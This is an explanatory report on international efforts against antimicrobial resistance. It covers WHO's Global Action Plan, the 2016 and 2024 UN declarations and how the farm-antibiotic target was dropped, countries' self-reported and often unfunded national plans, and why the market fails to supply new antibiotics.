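An opinion article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth argues that none of the four agencies has taken the lead. It adds that the UN has no headquarters secretariat to hold them and governments to their targets, and that WHO relies on consensus, voluntary commitments and moral persuasion. The first criticism is partly unfair, since WHO hosts the joint secretariat and took the original plan to its members before the other agencies did. But WHO can't direct FAO or WOAH, and it couldn't keep even Codex, which it helps run, in line with WHO's advice.

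Putting WHO formally in charge of the other three agencies might prevent them from giving conflicting advice, but it wouldn't allow WHO to fine a country or inspect its farms. Governments would have to grant those powers, and they have shown little sign of wanting to. Health Policy Watch reports that WOAH has met stiff resistance from agribusiness and vets even to more open data on drug use.

ReAct, an international network that campaigns on antibiotic resistance, is less dismissive. In *The Abuja high level ministerial meeting*, it credits the joint secretariat and the newer bodies with making global governance more structured, but warns that governance still depends on inconsistent self-reporting. Staff and money are also short. Fletcher describes budget cuts and uncertainty over leadership at the UN agencies. The ministers' conference planned for Abuja in 2026, where governments were to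 follow up on their commitments, was postponed until December. ReAct notes in *Abuja meeting postponed* that the reasons were not fully explained.

The best argument for the plan is that surveillance has grown a great deal since 2015, when there were no internationally agreed standards for collecting data on antibacterial resistance in people. WHO then launched its Global Antimicrobial Resistance and Use Surveillance System (GLASS). By 2024, 130 countries had enrolled and 104 had submitted national data on resistance. Only 74 countries submitted data on antimicrobial use at any point between 2021 and 2023.

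The plan deserves much of the credit for GLASS, because the Assembly asked WHO to build a global surveillance programme in the same resolution that adopted the plan. It deserves less credit for the data on animals, because WOAH was already developing its database when WHO wrote the plan. More than 170 countries now have national action plans. Some, including Britain, had a strategy before 2015, and others might have written one anyway, but the two-year deadline gave the rest a reason to start. Only about 10% of countries reported dedicated domestic funding for their plans in 2024.

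Countries also found it easier to agree on surveillance than on restraint, because adopting common reporting methods is closer to a stag hunt, where each country does best by cooperating if the others do, so they have less to gain from free riding.

Thailand's delegate made a different case for the plan at the 2026 Assembly, arguing that strong global mechanisms can sustain commitment when a change of government weakens interest at home. That seems plausible for work such as surveillance, which a health ministry can continue without much political attention. But sustained commitment can't make up for missing laboratories. *Draft updated global action plan on antimicrobial resistance* (2026), a statement from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, warns that limited testing leaves the places with the highest burden of resistance under-represented in global data.

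## What did states promise at the United Nations in 2016 and 2024?

The Global Action Plan came out of health and farming agencies, which have little influence over finance ministers. Governments have therefore twice taken AMR to the UN General Assembly, where presidents and prime ministers can speak for a whole government. In 2016 they promised to act but set no targets. In 2024 they promised to cut deaths associated with bacterial AMR by 10% by 2030 and set several smaller targets, but only after dropping a proposed 30% cut in antimicrobial use on farms. Neither declaration is legally binding, and existing data probably can't show whether states meet the target for deaths.

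### 2016: no numbers and a committee

The UN General Assembly's *Political declaration of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2016) took the Global Action Plan as its blueprint. According to FAO's summary, states agreed to write national action plans in line with it and to raise money for those plans and for research on new drugs and tests. They didn't specify how much money they would raise or how far antibiotic use should fall in people or animals.

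Part of the reason was a lack of data. WHO and WOAH had only started building their global databases the year before, and nobody had yet estimated deaths as thoroughly as researchers later did for 2019. The meeting was also meant mainly to raise awareness, according to CIDRAP's *UN calls for action, accountability on antimicrobial resistance*. But states could have asked each country to choose its own target, as the American environmental group NRDC pointed out in *Still Seeking UN Leadership to End Routine Livestock Drugs*. It noted that many European countries already measured antibiotic use per kilogram of livestock.

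States also asked the UN Secretary-General to set up an Inter-Agency Coordination Group to advise on sustaining global action. The request appears in the draft described in IISD's *Facilitator Releases Draft Outcome on Antimicrobial Resistance* (2016). The group could make recommendations but had no power over governments. Its April 2019 report, *No Time to Wait*, proposed a group of prominent leaders and an independent panel of experts. The Global Leaders Group began work in 2020, but the panel has taken much longer.

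### What changed in 2024

World leaders approved the second declaration on 26 September 2024, and the General Assembly formally adopted it on 7 October. The table compares it with the first.

| Subject | 2016 | 2024 | Deadline and check in the 2024 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | No target | 10% fewer deaths associated with bacterial AMR than the 4.95 million in 2019 | 2030; nobody named to measure it |
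| National action plans | Write one | Carry out an up-to-date plan with national targets | 2030; governments assess themselves |
| Money | Raise funds, with no amount | $100 million in international funding, to help at least 60% of countries fund their plans | 2030 for the plans; no date for the $100 million |
| Antibiotics for people | No target | At least 70% of global use from WHO's Access group | 2030; data that governments choose to report |
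| Antimicrobials on farms | No target | "Strive to meaningfully reduce" the quantity | 2030; data that governments choose to report |
| Laboratories | Improve surveillance | At least 80% of countries able to test every bacterium and fungus WHO monitors | 2030; no separate check |
| Follow-up | A coordination group and a report to the General Assembly | Reviews by the four agencies every two years and a report from the Secretary-General | New high-level meeting in 2029 |

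WOAH (2025) counts 44 commitments in the 2024 declaration. Only five include a percentage or a sum of money, and none of those five concerns farms or pollution. The target for reducing deaths appears in the introduction and isn't one of the 44.

The main targets are also global, and the declaration doesn't divide them between countries. If Access drugs make up only 65% of the world's antibiotic use in 2030, no single government will have broken its promise. Even a government with a low share could point to others with lower ones. States agreed to include national targets in their own plans, but each government decides what its targets will be.

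The $100 million is small. The UN General Assembly's *Political declaration of the high-level meeting on antimicrobial resistance* (2024) estimates that treating resistant infections could cost up to $412 billion a year, about 4,000 times as much. The money is meant to be "catalytic", meaning that it helps governments find other funds. It therefore doesn't need to cover the plans' full cost, but it would still have to attract a great deal of other money.

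Most of the monitoring relies on governments' own reports. States want 95% of countries to take part in the Tracking AMR Country Self-Assessment Survey (TrACSS), in which governments rate their own progress. A country counts towards the 95% if it responds, even if its answers are inaccurate. During the negotiations, the EU proposed a system for independently assessing each country's progress with verifiable data, and Britain proposed a voluntary system run by member states, but the adopted text includes neither.

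### How the farm target disappeared

The first draft of the United Nations' *Political Declaration of the High-level Meeting on Antimicrobial Resistance* (2024), dated 20 May, was more ambitious in several ways.

| Subject | First draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Antimicrobial use on farms | Cut by at least 30% by 2030 | "Strive to meaningfully reduce" by 2030 |
| Medically important drugs for growth promotion | Eliminate by 2030 | A "need to phase out", with no date |
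| Routine preventive use in healthy animals | A need to phase out medically important drugs | Encourage "prudent and responsible" preventive use |
| Access antibiotics | At least 80% of human use | At least 70% |
| Funding for national plans | 60% of countries with money set aside in national budgets | 60% of countries with funded plans, whatever the source |

A United Nations compilation of governments' edits from 6 June shows that the farm target faced opposition within three weeks. Russia wanted to delete it. The G77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, reserved its position, which left open whether it would accept the target. Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which negotiated together, proposed to reduce only "inappropriate use" and gave no figure. The United States kept the number 30 but proposed that states increase their implementation of animal health and stewardship programmes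 by 30%, which a country could do while its farms used more antibiotics than before.

Britain and the EU kept the 30% cut. The EU's version would have let countries set different national targets that contributed to the global one, with a common method of measurement and some allowance for cuts they had already made.

The target was ambitious because livestock numbers are growing. If the total weight of farm animals rose by 10% by 2030, cutting the quantity of drugs by 30% would require a 36% cut per kilogram of animal. WOAH's most recent figures showed a fall of about 5% per kilogram over two years. Even so, Javier Yugueros-Marcos, WOAH's head of AMR, told the non-profit U.S. Right to Know that data supported the target and that the world could achieve it.

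In U.S. Right to Know's *US pressure weakens global commitments on antimicrobial resistance*, the US health department defended its position. It called reduction targets arbitrary because they don't allow for antimicrobials that sick animals need, and said that governments first need better data on which drugs farmers use and why. The objection has some merit, because a country could meet a target based on weight by leaving sick animals untreated or by switching to drugs that work at lower doses. But the 30% target was global, so countries with little waste could have cut less than others. The United States also already published annual sales figures, which were good enough to show whether sales were falling.

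Drug and poultry companies lobbied against the target too. The Animal Health Institute, which represents American makers of animal medicines, said in an internal email that it was concerned about "volumetric reductions and growth promotion". The International Poultry Council's representative called the targets "not science based" and preferred to assess the risk of each use in each species.

U.S. Right to Know blames the industry and the four wealthy meat-producing countries for the loss of the target. *UN Draft AMR Declaration Drops Targets for Cutting Animal Antibiotic Use* (Cullinan, 2024) repeats this account. The industry and those countries probably did contribute, but the account omits Russia's opposition and the G77's reservation. States were negotiating by consensus, so the target might have failed even if the United States had supported it.

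One group's influence is clearest in the text on preventive use. The United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand deleted the call to phase out routine preventive use in healthy animals. Australia, Canada and New Zealand also proposed to "encourage the responsible and prudent use" of medically important drugs for prevention, and the adopted text uses almost the same words. The EU, by contrast, had wanted to end all antimicrobial growth promotion by 2028.

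Nobody has published a record of the final bargaining. The United Nations (2024) timetable allowed for four rounds of talks between May and July. The diplomats leading the negotiations then put a text under "silence procedure" on 9 August, which meant it would stand unless a government objected by a deadline. ReAct (2024) called that text "very watered down" compared with the mid-July version. Governments objected, and the United Nations' *Political Declaration of the High-level Meeting* (2024) shows that another version was under silence procedure on 30 August. The draft of 9 September no longer included the 30% figure.

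That month, a WOAH official told reporters that countries would develop their own farm targets instead, but few countries had reported one to WOAH by 2025.

### Who objected to which numbers

Other governments also resisted targets they would have had to meet themselves. The G77 wanted to delete the goal that 60% of countries pay for their plans from national budgets, and to replace the percentage for Access antibiotics with a promise to expand the use of these drugs. It also proposed that rich countries give poorer ones at least $100 million a year through a UN trust fund for AMR. The adopted text mentions $100 million only once, without "a year", and doesn't require rich countries to pay it. It keeps the 60% goal but counts a plan as funded even if foreign donors pay for it.

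Rich countries didn't win every dispute. Their objections to the text on finance and technology sharing helped break the silence in August, according to *No consensus yet on Political Declaration on AMR for UN General Assembly* (2024) by Third World Network, an advocacy group that focuses on developing countries. Switzerland, Israel and the EU tried to specify that companies would share technology voluntarily and on mutually agreed terms. But the adopted paragraph on technology transfer is word for word the same as in the first draft. The drafters had taken it from a declaration on universal health coverage that states approved in 2023, which probably made it harder to reopen. The 30% farm target had no such precedent at the General Assembly.

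In 2022, a smaller group of 47 countries had already endorsed a manifesto with numerical targets for antimicrobial use in farm animals, at a ministerial conference in Muscat, Oman. The United States did not endorse it. Governments that disliked the manifesto could stay out, so the others could keep the targets. At the General Assembly, the agreement had to include those governments, so the text had to be acceptable to them.

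### The panel that was due in 2025

In 2019, the Inter-Agency Coordination Group proposed an Independent Panel on Evidence for Action to give governments regular scientific advice across human, animal and environmental health. The first draft of the 2024 declaration called for the panel to be set up by 2025 to monitor trends and give states regular guidance.

Governments disagreed about how much freedom the expert panel should have. Britain wanted the four agencies to support the panel but not control it. It also wanted the panel to report directly to member states by September 2026 and to draft global targets for them to consider. Switzerland and the EU wanted the panel to suggest or update targets. The American version limited it to updates and technical guidance. The G77 reserved its position, and Russia proposed deleting the panel.

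The adopted text keeps the word "independent" but gives states control over the panel's design. It invites the four agencies to establish the panel in 2025, after consulting all member states on its "composition, mandate, scope and deliverables". The panel's job is now to "facilitate the generation and use" of evidence, and the text no longer mentions monitoring trends or proposing targets. The panel must also use existing resources, so it may get little new money.

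Governments may take a panel's findings more seriously if they helped to set it up, and a panel of experts from a few rich countries would have trouble persuading other countries. Governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line, and those summaries are still influential. But a state that doesn't want scrutiny of its farms could use the consultation to keep farm targets off the panel's agenda. That risk would be smaller if states could comment on the panel's questions but scientists chose its members and wrote its conclusions.

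The panel missed its 2025 deadline. The updated Global Action Plan of May 2026 lists it among established bodies, but in November 2026 Obinna reported in Vanguard that work was still "advancing towards establishing" it and that WHO expected to launch it at a ministerial conference in Abuja, Nigeria. Both accounts could be right if the agencies had formally created the panel but it had not started work. Either way, governments had received no advice from it seven years after the coordination group proposed it.

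### Abuja

The 2024 declaration gives these ministerial conferences a role in assessing countries' progress. The previous conference was held in Saudi Arabia in November 2024, less than two months after leaders approved the declaration, when there was hardly any progress to assess. The Abuja conference is therefore the first real opportunity to assess progress. Nigeria originally planned to host it from 28 to 30 June 2026, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria to Host Landmark Global AMR Summit Amid Rising Drug Resistance Concerns*, but it was moved to 6–8 December.

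The Abuja conference had not met as of 4 December 2026. The organisers planned to launch the panel and the updated Global Action Plan there, and to review how far countries had kept their promises. Jean-Pierre Nyemazi, who directs the four agencies' joint secretariat, told journalists that the gap between pledges and implementation "remains wide". Ministers can make new pledges at Abuja, but the conference can't enforce those or earlier ones.

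### Can anyone verify the death target?

A 10% cut from 4.95 million deaths a year would mean about 495,000 fewer. This looks possible in theory, since the declaration cites an estimate that better infection control, vaccination, water and sanitation could prevent over 750,000 AMR deaths a year in low- and middle-income countries. allAfrica's *Drug-Resistant Bacterial Infections Kill 1m People Annually* reports that Nyemazi also considers a 10% cut achievable.

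The first draft aimed to cut deaths "caused by" AMR, which numbered about 1.27 million in 2019. The United States proposed using the 4.95 million deaths associated with AMR instead, and the adopted text does. This almost quadrupled the number of deaths states promised to prevent, but it also tied the target less closely to resistance, because clean water or better hospital care can reduce associated deaths even if bacteria become more resistant.

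The baseline's uncertainty interval runs from 3.62 to 6.57 million deaths, making it about six times as wide as the promised cut. Researchers could still detect a change, because a model that overestimates deaths by 20% in both 2019 and 2030 will give the right percentage change. But the errors won't stay constant if countries' data improve or the researchers change their methods.

Naghavi and colleagues' later study estimates 4.71 million associated deaths in 2021, about 5% below the baseline and half the reduction that states set as their target three years later. But the two figures come from different versions of the model, and measures against COVID-19 had reduced the spread of other infections in 2021. To judge fairly whether the target has been met, researchers would have to estimate deaths in both 2019 and 2030 with the same model, which states didn't ask anyone to do in the declaration.

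Any such test would also come late. The estimate for 2019 appeared in 2022, and the one for 2021 appeared in 2024. With similar delays, leaders at the 2029 meeting would have figures for about 2026, and an estimate for 2030 would appear in about 2033.

The countries with the most deaths often have the poorest data. Nigeria's national action plan estimates that 263,400 deaths there in 2019 were associated with drug resistance, about 5% of the world total, and warns that this figure is probably too low. allAfrica's *Nigeria Admits Gaps in Tracking Drug-Resistant Infections* reports that the health minister, Muhammad Pate, acknowledges gaps in surveillance, and cites a study in which only 7.3% of 302 Nigerian laboratories were fully ready to monitor resistance. If better testing led researchers to raise Nigeria's figure by 20%, the global total would rise by about 53,000 deaths, a tenth of the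 promised cut, even if no more people were dying.

Down To Earth goes further and claims that around 80% of countries have no means of monitoring resistance. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 104 countries that had sent national data to WHO by 2024, although many of them had weak monitoring systems.

Direct measurement would help more than further modelling. In December 2025 Nigeria began its first nationally representative survey of resistance, which is due to cover 40 to 45 randomly chosen health facilities and about 35,000 patients with suspected bloodstream infections. If Nigeria repeats the survey in 2030, it could see whether resistance and deaths among such patients had changed. It has no comparable survey from 2019, the baseline year states chose.

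## Do countries fund and carry out their national action plans?

Nearly every country now has a national action plan on AMR, as the Global Action Plan asks, but in 2024 only 18 countries reported a specific provision for the plan in the national budget, none of them low-income or lower-middle-income. Many more say they are carrying out their plans, presumably with money from other budgets or foreign donors. Most of the evidence is reported by governments themselves, so it is more reliable on whether a plan or law exists than on whether anything has changed in clinics or on farms.

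### How governments grade themselves

The Tracking AMR Country Self-Assessment Survey (TrACSS) is the only worldwide system for monitoring national plans. It has run every year since 2017, and officials responsible for AMR in each country's health, farming, food and environment departments fill it in. They answer some questions with a yes or no, but many with a level from A to E. On infection prevention in health care, for example, A means a country has no national programme, B and C mean it has one but carries it out in only some health facilities or none, and D and E mean the programme operates nationwide. WHO, FAO, UNEP and WOAH's *Global Database for Tracking Antimicrobial Resistance (AMR) Country Self-Assessment Survey (TrACSS)* labels the levels from "None" to "Sustained".

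WHO's *Stakeholders finalize Nepal's 2026 AMR self-assessment survey responses* (2026) describes how Nepal reviewed its progress at a one-day workshop for more than 30 people from health, farming, food and the environment. Such a meeting lets a vet challenge a health official's claims, but many of those present were probably judging their own work. The agencies publish each country's answers online, where anyone can compare them with the global average. Drake et al. (2026), who used the survey to study how countries govern AMR surveillance, caution that nobody verifies the answers and that officials may say what they think others want to hear.

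Trends are unreliable too, because the agencies revised the questionnaire extensively in 2022 and changed it again in 2025. Drake et al. found that countries' average grade for progress on their plans fell slightly between 2019 and 2024. But the agencies had made the grades harder to reach, so a country could have done more work and still received a lower grade.

### Which figure answers which question

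WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) reports that 173 countries had developed plans, up from 79 in 2017. Of WHO's 194 member states, 183 answered the 2026 survey, and 95% of those had a plan. Most of the growth came by 2022, when about 90% of the countries that replied already had a plan. Much of the increase since then reflects more countries answering the survey.

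Writing a national action plan is easier than funding it or carrying it out. The 2024 figures below come from WHO, FAO, UNEP and WOAH's *Implementing the global action plan on antimicrobial resistance* (2025).

| What governments reported | Year | Countries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| They have a plan | 2026 | 173 | 89% of all 194 members |
| They are carrying it out | 2024 | 124 | 67% of the 186 that replied |
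| They have costed and budgeted it, and monitor it | 2024 | 54 | 29% of the 186 that replied |
| They finance, carry out and monitor it | 2026 | 42 | 22% of all 194 members |
| The national budget has a specific provision for it | 2024 | 18 | 10% of the 186 that replied |

The 10% covers only money that a government has set aside specifically for its plan. The 22% covers countries that report "both the necessary funding and full implementation of national AMR action plans", but WHO doesn't specify where the money comes from. WHO's announcement doesn't give the number of countries, but The Straits Times quotes a WHO officer who put it at 42. That is 22% of all members, or 23% of those that replied. The article's "less than one in five" is a mistake, since 42 is more than a fifth of either total.

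Down To Earth puts the share with budgets at 11% but cites no source. The 18 countries with a budget provision are 11% of the 170 that reported having a plan in 2024, so Down To Earth is probably reporting the same finding with a smaller denominator.

The 42 countries in 2026 may not represent a real fall from the 54 that had costed, budgeted and monitored plans in 2024, because the questionnaire changed in between and it is easier to cost a plan than to pay for it. Both figures are far below the 117 countries needed to meet the UN's target of funded plans in 60% of countries by 2030.

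### Budgets with no money in them

| Income group | Have costed and budgeted the plan, and monitor it (2024) | Have a provision in the national budget (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 34% | 26% |
| Upper-middle | 12% | 4% |
| Lower-middle | 34% | 0% |
| Low | 42% | 0% |

Low-income countries were the most likely to say they had costed and budgeted their plans, yet none of them had a specific provision in the national budget. A health ministry can, for example, cost and budget a $5 million laboratory network in its plan even if the finance ministry has promised no money. Such plans are still useful to foreign donors looking for projects to fund, which may be why poorer countries produce so many of them.

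The 10% figure has the opposite problem, because it misses money that governments spend on AMR through ordinary budgets. A hospital can employ an infection-control nurse whether or not the national budget has a line for AMR. Three-quarters of high-income countries reported no specific provision, yet 63% of high-income countries said that infection-prevention programmes operated nationwide, compared with 12% of low-income countries. The four agencies recommend building the main AMR activities into each sector's own plans and budgets, so a country that took this advice might have no separate provision to report.

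### Comparing the answers with other evidence

One way to check countries' claims that they collect data is to see whether they send any to WHO. In 2024, 100 countries reported a standardised national system for tracking resistance in people, and 104 had submitted data on resistance. That year, 92 countries reported a system for monitoring antimicrobial sales for human use, but only 74 had submitted data on use at any point from 2021 to 2023. The totals are close enough to suggest that governments aren't inventing surveillance systems on a large scale, though the countries behind each pair of totals may differ and the data may be poor.

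In the 2024 survey, 92% of countries said they had laws or regulations on prescribing and selling antimicrobials for people. WHO's Eastern Mediterranean office says that many countries regulate sales but, with a few exceptions, implement the regulations poorly. Both statements can be true because the survey covers only whether the rules exist. A government can truthfully report that the law requires a prescription while most of its pharmacies ignore it. Similarly, a country with one capable reference laboratory can say that it can test for resistance, even if most of its hospitals can't send samples there.

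AMR Insights' *Evaluation of antimicrobial resistance governance across 193 countries* (2026) describes an academic index that rose from 30.7 to 44.5 out of 100 between 2017 and 2022. Many countries had developed policies, but implementation and monitoring remained limited, especially for animals and the environment. The researchers built the index partly from policy documents, so a government could raise its score by publishing a plan without carrying it out.

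Outside inspection would be a better test. Under the International Health Regulations, states also grade their own readiness for health emergencies. Doubts about those grades led to Joint External Evaluations, in which experts from other countries review the evidence with local officials. Drake et al. suggest checking TrACSS in a similar way, although they did not do so themselves. Expert visits cost more and happen less often, so they could only supplement the annual survey.

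### Madagascar and Zimbabwe

In Madagascar, a low-income country, recent work on AMR has relied on a foreign-funded programme. The AMR Multi-Partner Trust Fund, which FAO, WHO and WOAH launched in 2019 to help countries carry out their plans, supported six countries in 2025. WHO, FAO, UNEP and WOAH's *Antimicrobial Resistance Multi-Partner Trust Fund* (2026) reports that Madagascar strengthened its laboratories and surveillance, including for animals, which allows it to take part in FAO's international database. In December 2025 Madagascar also approved its first national communication plan on AMR, a five-year plan. The laboratory work already adds to what the country can do, but the communication plan is one more plan that needs funding.

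Zimbabwe, a lower-middle-income country, has measured a problem with its veterinary medicines but has not yet fixed it. With the Trust Fund's support, its medicines regulator collected 309 samples in nine of the country's ten provinces, and 39% failed. If inspectors concentrated on suspect products, the failure rate across the whole market would be lower, but even half that rate would be serious. The regulator now has to remove the bad products from the market, and according to the Trust Fund's report, enforcement still needs support. The project helped Zimbabwe obtain more money from the Pandemic Fund, which finances preparation for outbreaks, and the Trust Fund has selected the country for a second project.

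Better information doesn't necessarily change what doctors prescribe. The Trust Fund found that the countries it supported still relied mostly on Watch antibiotics, the group with a higher risk of resistance. Governments were buying broad-spectrum drugs, and doctors often had no test to show that a narrower one would work. Doctors can't follow a national plan that recommends Access drugs if their clinic stocks only Watch drugs. According to Health Policy Watch, Zambia's delegation told the 2026 World Health Assembly that more than half of the country's prescriptions were for Watch drugs, and that resistance to some common antibiotics exceeded 80% in its larger referral hospitals.

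### The loss of foreign aid

Britain's Fleming Fund was the leading aid programme for AMR surveillance. It committed up to £475 million between April 2016 and March 2026, supported 22 countries and then ended.

Drake et al. tried to measure the Fund's effect by comparing changes in supported countries' TrACSS answers between 2019 and 2024 with changes in similar countries' answers. For surveillance of resistance in people, supported countries improved by 0.11 more than other countries eligible for aid. This is a little under half a grade, since a full grade is worth 0.25. Supported countries were also about 25% more likely to report using surveillance data in decisions about animal health.

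This is modest evidence that the money helped. Drake et al. had trouble finding a good comparison group, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for other differences between countries. Governments that receive aid also have a reason to report progress. All nine researchers had worked on the official evaluation of the Fund, which partly paid for their analysis. An earlier evaluation in 2023 found that supported countries were reviewing their data, but it was hard to identify what they had done as a result.

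The Multi-Partner Trust Fund is much too small to replace the Fleming Fund. It aims to raise $100 million by 2030 and hopes to support more than 40 countries by then. Even if it raised the full amount and spent it all on country projects, 40 countries would get an average of $2.5 million each, spread over several years. It selected ten new projects to start in 2026, three of them second phases in countries it had already supported. The Fleming Fund's closure also removes one of the Trust Fund's own contributors. The Trust Fund's current donors have said they are willing to continue until 2030, but want others to join them.

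WHO is under financial pressure as well. The United States, for many years its largest donor, announced in January 2025 that it would leave the organisation. The effect on surveillance can't be seen yet, because WHO's latest global figures for resistance are from 2023. In the 2026 survey, just over half of countries still reported having systems to track resistance and antibiotic use, much as in 2024. But a country can still report having a surveillance system after its laboratories run short of supplies.

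Funding cuts could also distort the remaining data on resistance. Dawn reports that countries with weak surveillance show higher levels of resistance. Some of that difference is probably real, but some may arise because poorly funded laboratories often test only the sickest patients. A funding cut could therefore raise measured resistance even if actual resistance stayed the same.

### Paperwork or a first step?

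Down To Earth calls unfunded plans "a mere exercise in paperwork". Drake et al. cite Rubin and Munkholm, who argued in 2022 that poorer countries were copying the form of other countries' plans while richer ones were posturing. The budget figures and the gap between laws and their enforcement support this view.

The record on surveillance is better. Drake et al. found that poorer countries were catching up with richer ones between 2019 and 2024, with particularly strong gains in South-East Asia. But they found clear global progress on only four of the 15 indicators they examined, two on surveillance and two on rules for antimicrobials in animals. They think critics expect too much from international guidance, which can set standards but can't make a government follow them.

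Plans may also need time to work. The 193-country study found measurable improvements in AMR about five years after countries adopted their plans. If that is right, it is too soon to judge many newer plans. But the study covers only 2017 to 2022, so the five-year finding must come largely from countries that adopted plans early. Those countries may already have had better health systems or more committed governments, and might have improved without a plan.

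The Fleming Fund's results suggest that capacity can grow without much progress on the wider plan. Supported countries reported greater gains in surveillance than others, but no greater progress on their national plans, which the Fund had not set out to improve. A plan can still help a donor decide what to pay for, and officials can use it to hold their own government to its commitments. Money and laboratories don't guarantee results. Britain has both, but it was on course to meet only one of the five main targets in its 2019 plan.

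## Why does the market fail to supply new antibiotics, and have the remedies worked?

Stewardship makes new antibiotics harder to sell. Doctors should keep a good new antibiotic for infections that older drugs can't cure, but a company that sells only a few courses may never recover what it spent on development. Governments, charities and drug companies have tried push incentives, which pay for research before a drug exists, and pull incentives, which reward a drug that reaches the market. Push funding has helped a few drugs through their trials. The pull incentives now in place are mostly too small or too new to have changed what companies develop, and the largest proposal, in the United States, has gone without a floor vote since 2020.

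### A drug that should sell slowly

The most profitable drugs tend to be expensive or taken for years. Antibiotics are usually taken for a week or two, and the old ones that still cure most infections are cheap. A new antibiotic that overcomes resistance is valuable mainly as insurance, because hospitals want it in stock for the rare patient whom nothing else can save. But hospitals normally pay only for the doses they use. Holding a drug in reserve until doctors need it is not a viable business for its maker, according to NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model*.

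Suppose a new antibiotic brings in $25 million a year for ten years. Investors discount later income because they could invest their money elsewhere in the meantime. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the first year's income is worth $22.7 million at launch and the tenth year's is worth $9.6 million. The total for all ten years is 25 × (1 − 1.1^−10) ÷ 0.1, or about $154 million.

Development costs much more than that. The health economists Wouters, McKee and Luyten estimated in 2020 that the median cost of bringing a new drug to market was about $1 billion, including failures and the cost of tying up money for years. Their estimate covers drugs of all kinds and relies on companies that published their spending, so the figure for a typical antibiotic could be quite different. To be worth $1 billion at launch, a drug would have to earn about $163 million a year for ten years, six and a half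 times as much as the antibiotic in the example. Even if development cost only $300 million, that antibiotic would recover about half of it.

This calculation also treats all the income as profit. After approval, a company still has to make the drug, monitor its safety, track resistance to it and employ people to supply it. If that costs $30 million a year, a drug that brings in $25 million a year loses money, even if someone else paid for all the research.

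### Ten months after approval

Achaogen, a small California company, spent about 15 years developing plazomicin, which kills many gut bacteria that resist carbapenems. The US government contributed more than $100 million. The FDA approved the drug in June 2018 for complicated urinary tract infections, but not for bloodstream infections, which Achaogen had studied in only a small trial. Sales for the rest of that year were less than $1 million. Achaogen filed for bankruptcy in April 2019, and the Indian company Cipla bought most of the rights to plazomicin for a tiny fraction of what it had cost to develop.

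That same year, WHO added plazomicin to its list of essential medicines. Yet the drug is still so hard to get that a plan to study it in children will probably lead to no trials, according to WHO's *Analysis of antibacterial agents in clinical and preclinical development* (2025).

Achaogen had problems specific to its drug, plazomicin, which belongs to a class of antibiotics that can damage the kidneys and hearing. Doctors already had some alternatives, and the FDA's narrow approval limited sales further. But investors had once valued the company at over $1 billion, so they hadn't expected approval to be worth so little. Melinta, which had four antibiotics on the market, filed for bankruptcy in December 2019.

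An antibiotic can stay on the market after its maker goes bankrupt. Cipla took over plazomicin, and Melinta kept selling its drugs after a restructuring. Senator Bennet's office (2026), which supports new American incentives, therefore goes too far in claiming that many bankrupt antibiotic companies stopped producing their drugs completely. But investors lose their money in a bankruptcy, which discourages them from funding the next drug.

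### What is still in development

Large companies could absorb such losses, but many have left the field. AstraZeneca sold most of its antibiotics business to Pfizer in 2016, and Novartis and Sanofi gave up their antibiotic research in 2018. GSK, Roche and Shionogi are among those that remain. Small companies with no other products to support a loss-making antibiotic now do most of the early work. AMR Insights' *Antibacterial products in preclinical development for bacterial priority pathogens* (2025) reports that 232 products had not yet reached human trials, that small and very small private organisations were developing most of them, and that about 94% were in high-income countries.

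WHO counted 90 antibacterial products in human trials or under regulatory review in February 2025, down from 97 in 2023. Fifty were traditional antibiotics. The other 40 included antibodies and bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Since the previous count, companies had withdrawn ten products and regulators had approved four, while only five had entered trials. (Those changes alone would leave 88, so WHO must have made other adjustments.)

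Many of the 50 traditional antibiotics are variants of older ones, so bacteria that resist the older drugs may also resist the new ones, which is called cross-resistance. WHO calls a drug innovative if it has no known cross-resistance with existing drugs. If there isn't enough data to tell, WHO looks for signs such as a new chemical class, a new target in the bacterium or a new way of killing it.

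| Traditional antibiotics in development | Tuberculosis | Other priority bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 18 | 27 |
| No known cross-resistance | 6 | 5 |
| Too little data, but signs of innovation | 3 | 10 |

Six of the ten in the bottom right cell belong to a new chemical class. ESCMID's *WHO reports on antibacterial agents, diagnostics and AMR surveillance* describes 15 of the 90 products as innovative. Those 15 came from a group of 27, and WHO assessed the tuberculosis drugs separately, so the innovative share is higher than 15 in 90. More worrying, only five of the 15 work against the bacteria WHO ranks as critical.

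Regulators still approve new drugs. The four approved since the previous count were cefepime-enmetazobactam in the United States and Europe, sulopenem in the United States, nafithromycin in India and fluorothiazinone in Russia. WHO judged none of the first three innovative. Fluorothiazinone, which makes bacteria less able to cause disease, was the first non-traditional product against a WHO priority bacterium to be approved anywhere. In March 2025, the FDA approved GSK's gepotidacin for urinary tract infections in women and in girls aged 12 and over. It belongs to a new class that stops bacteria from copying their DNA. In December 2025, the FDA approved zoliflodacin, another new type of antibiotic, for gonorrhoea.

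New antibiotics are scarce partly because they are hard to discover, as well as because they sell poorly. Between 1995 and 2001, GSK ran about 70 large screens for potential antibiotics and found only five promising leads. Gram-negative bacteria are especially hard to kill because their outer membrane keeps many chemicals out and their pumps expel others. Non-traditional products have also been risky. WHO found that companies had withdrawn two of five in the last stage of trials, compared with one of 16 traditional antibiotics. Higher payments for successful drugs should attract more researchers, but each success may still take many failures.

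### Push funding

Push funding reduces how much money a company risks. Suppose a final trial costs $100 million and has a 60% chance of leading to approval, and an approved drug would be worth $154 million. The expected return is $92 million, so the company won't run the trial. A $20 million grant would cut the company's cost to $80 million and make the trial worthwhile. A pull incentive that raised the drug's value to $200 million would also work, by raising the expected return to $120 million. The funder pays for the grant even if the trial fails, but pays the pull incentive only if the trial succeeds.

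CARB-X, a partnership based at Boston University, has funded early antibiotic research since 2016. In 2022 the US government promised it up to $300 million over ten years, and the British charity Wellcome up to $70 million over three. By early 2025 CARB-X had helped bring diagnostic tests to market, but no drug. A drug that was in a laboratory in 2016 could easily need more than a decade to reach patients, so the lack of one doesn't prove that CARB-X has failed. But nobody yet knows how many drugs the money will produce, or whether their makers will survive once the grants end.

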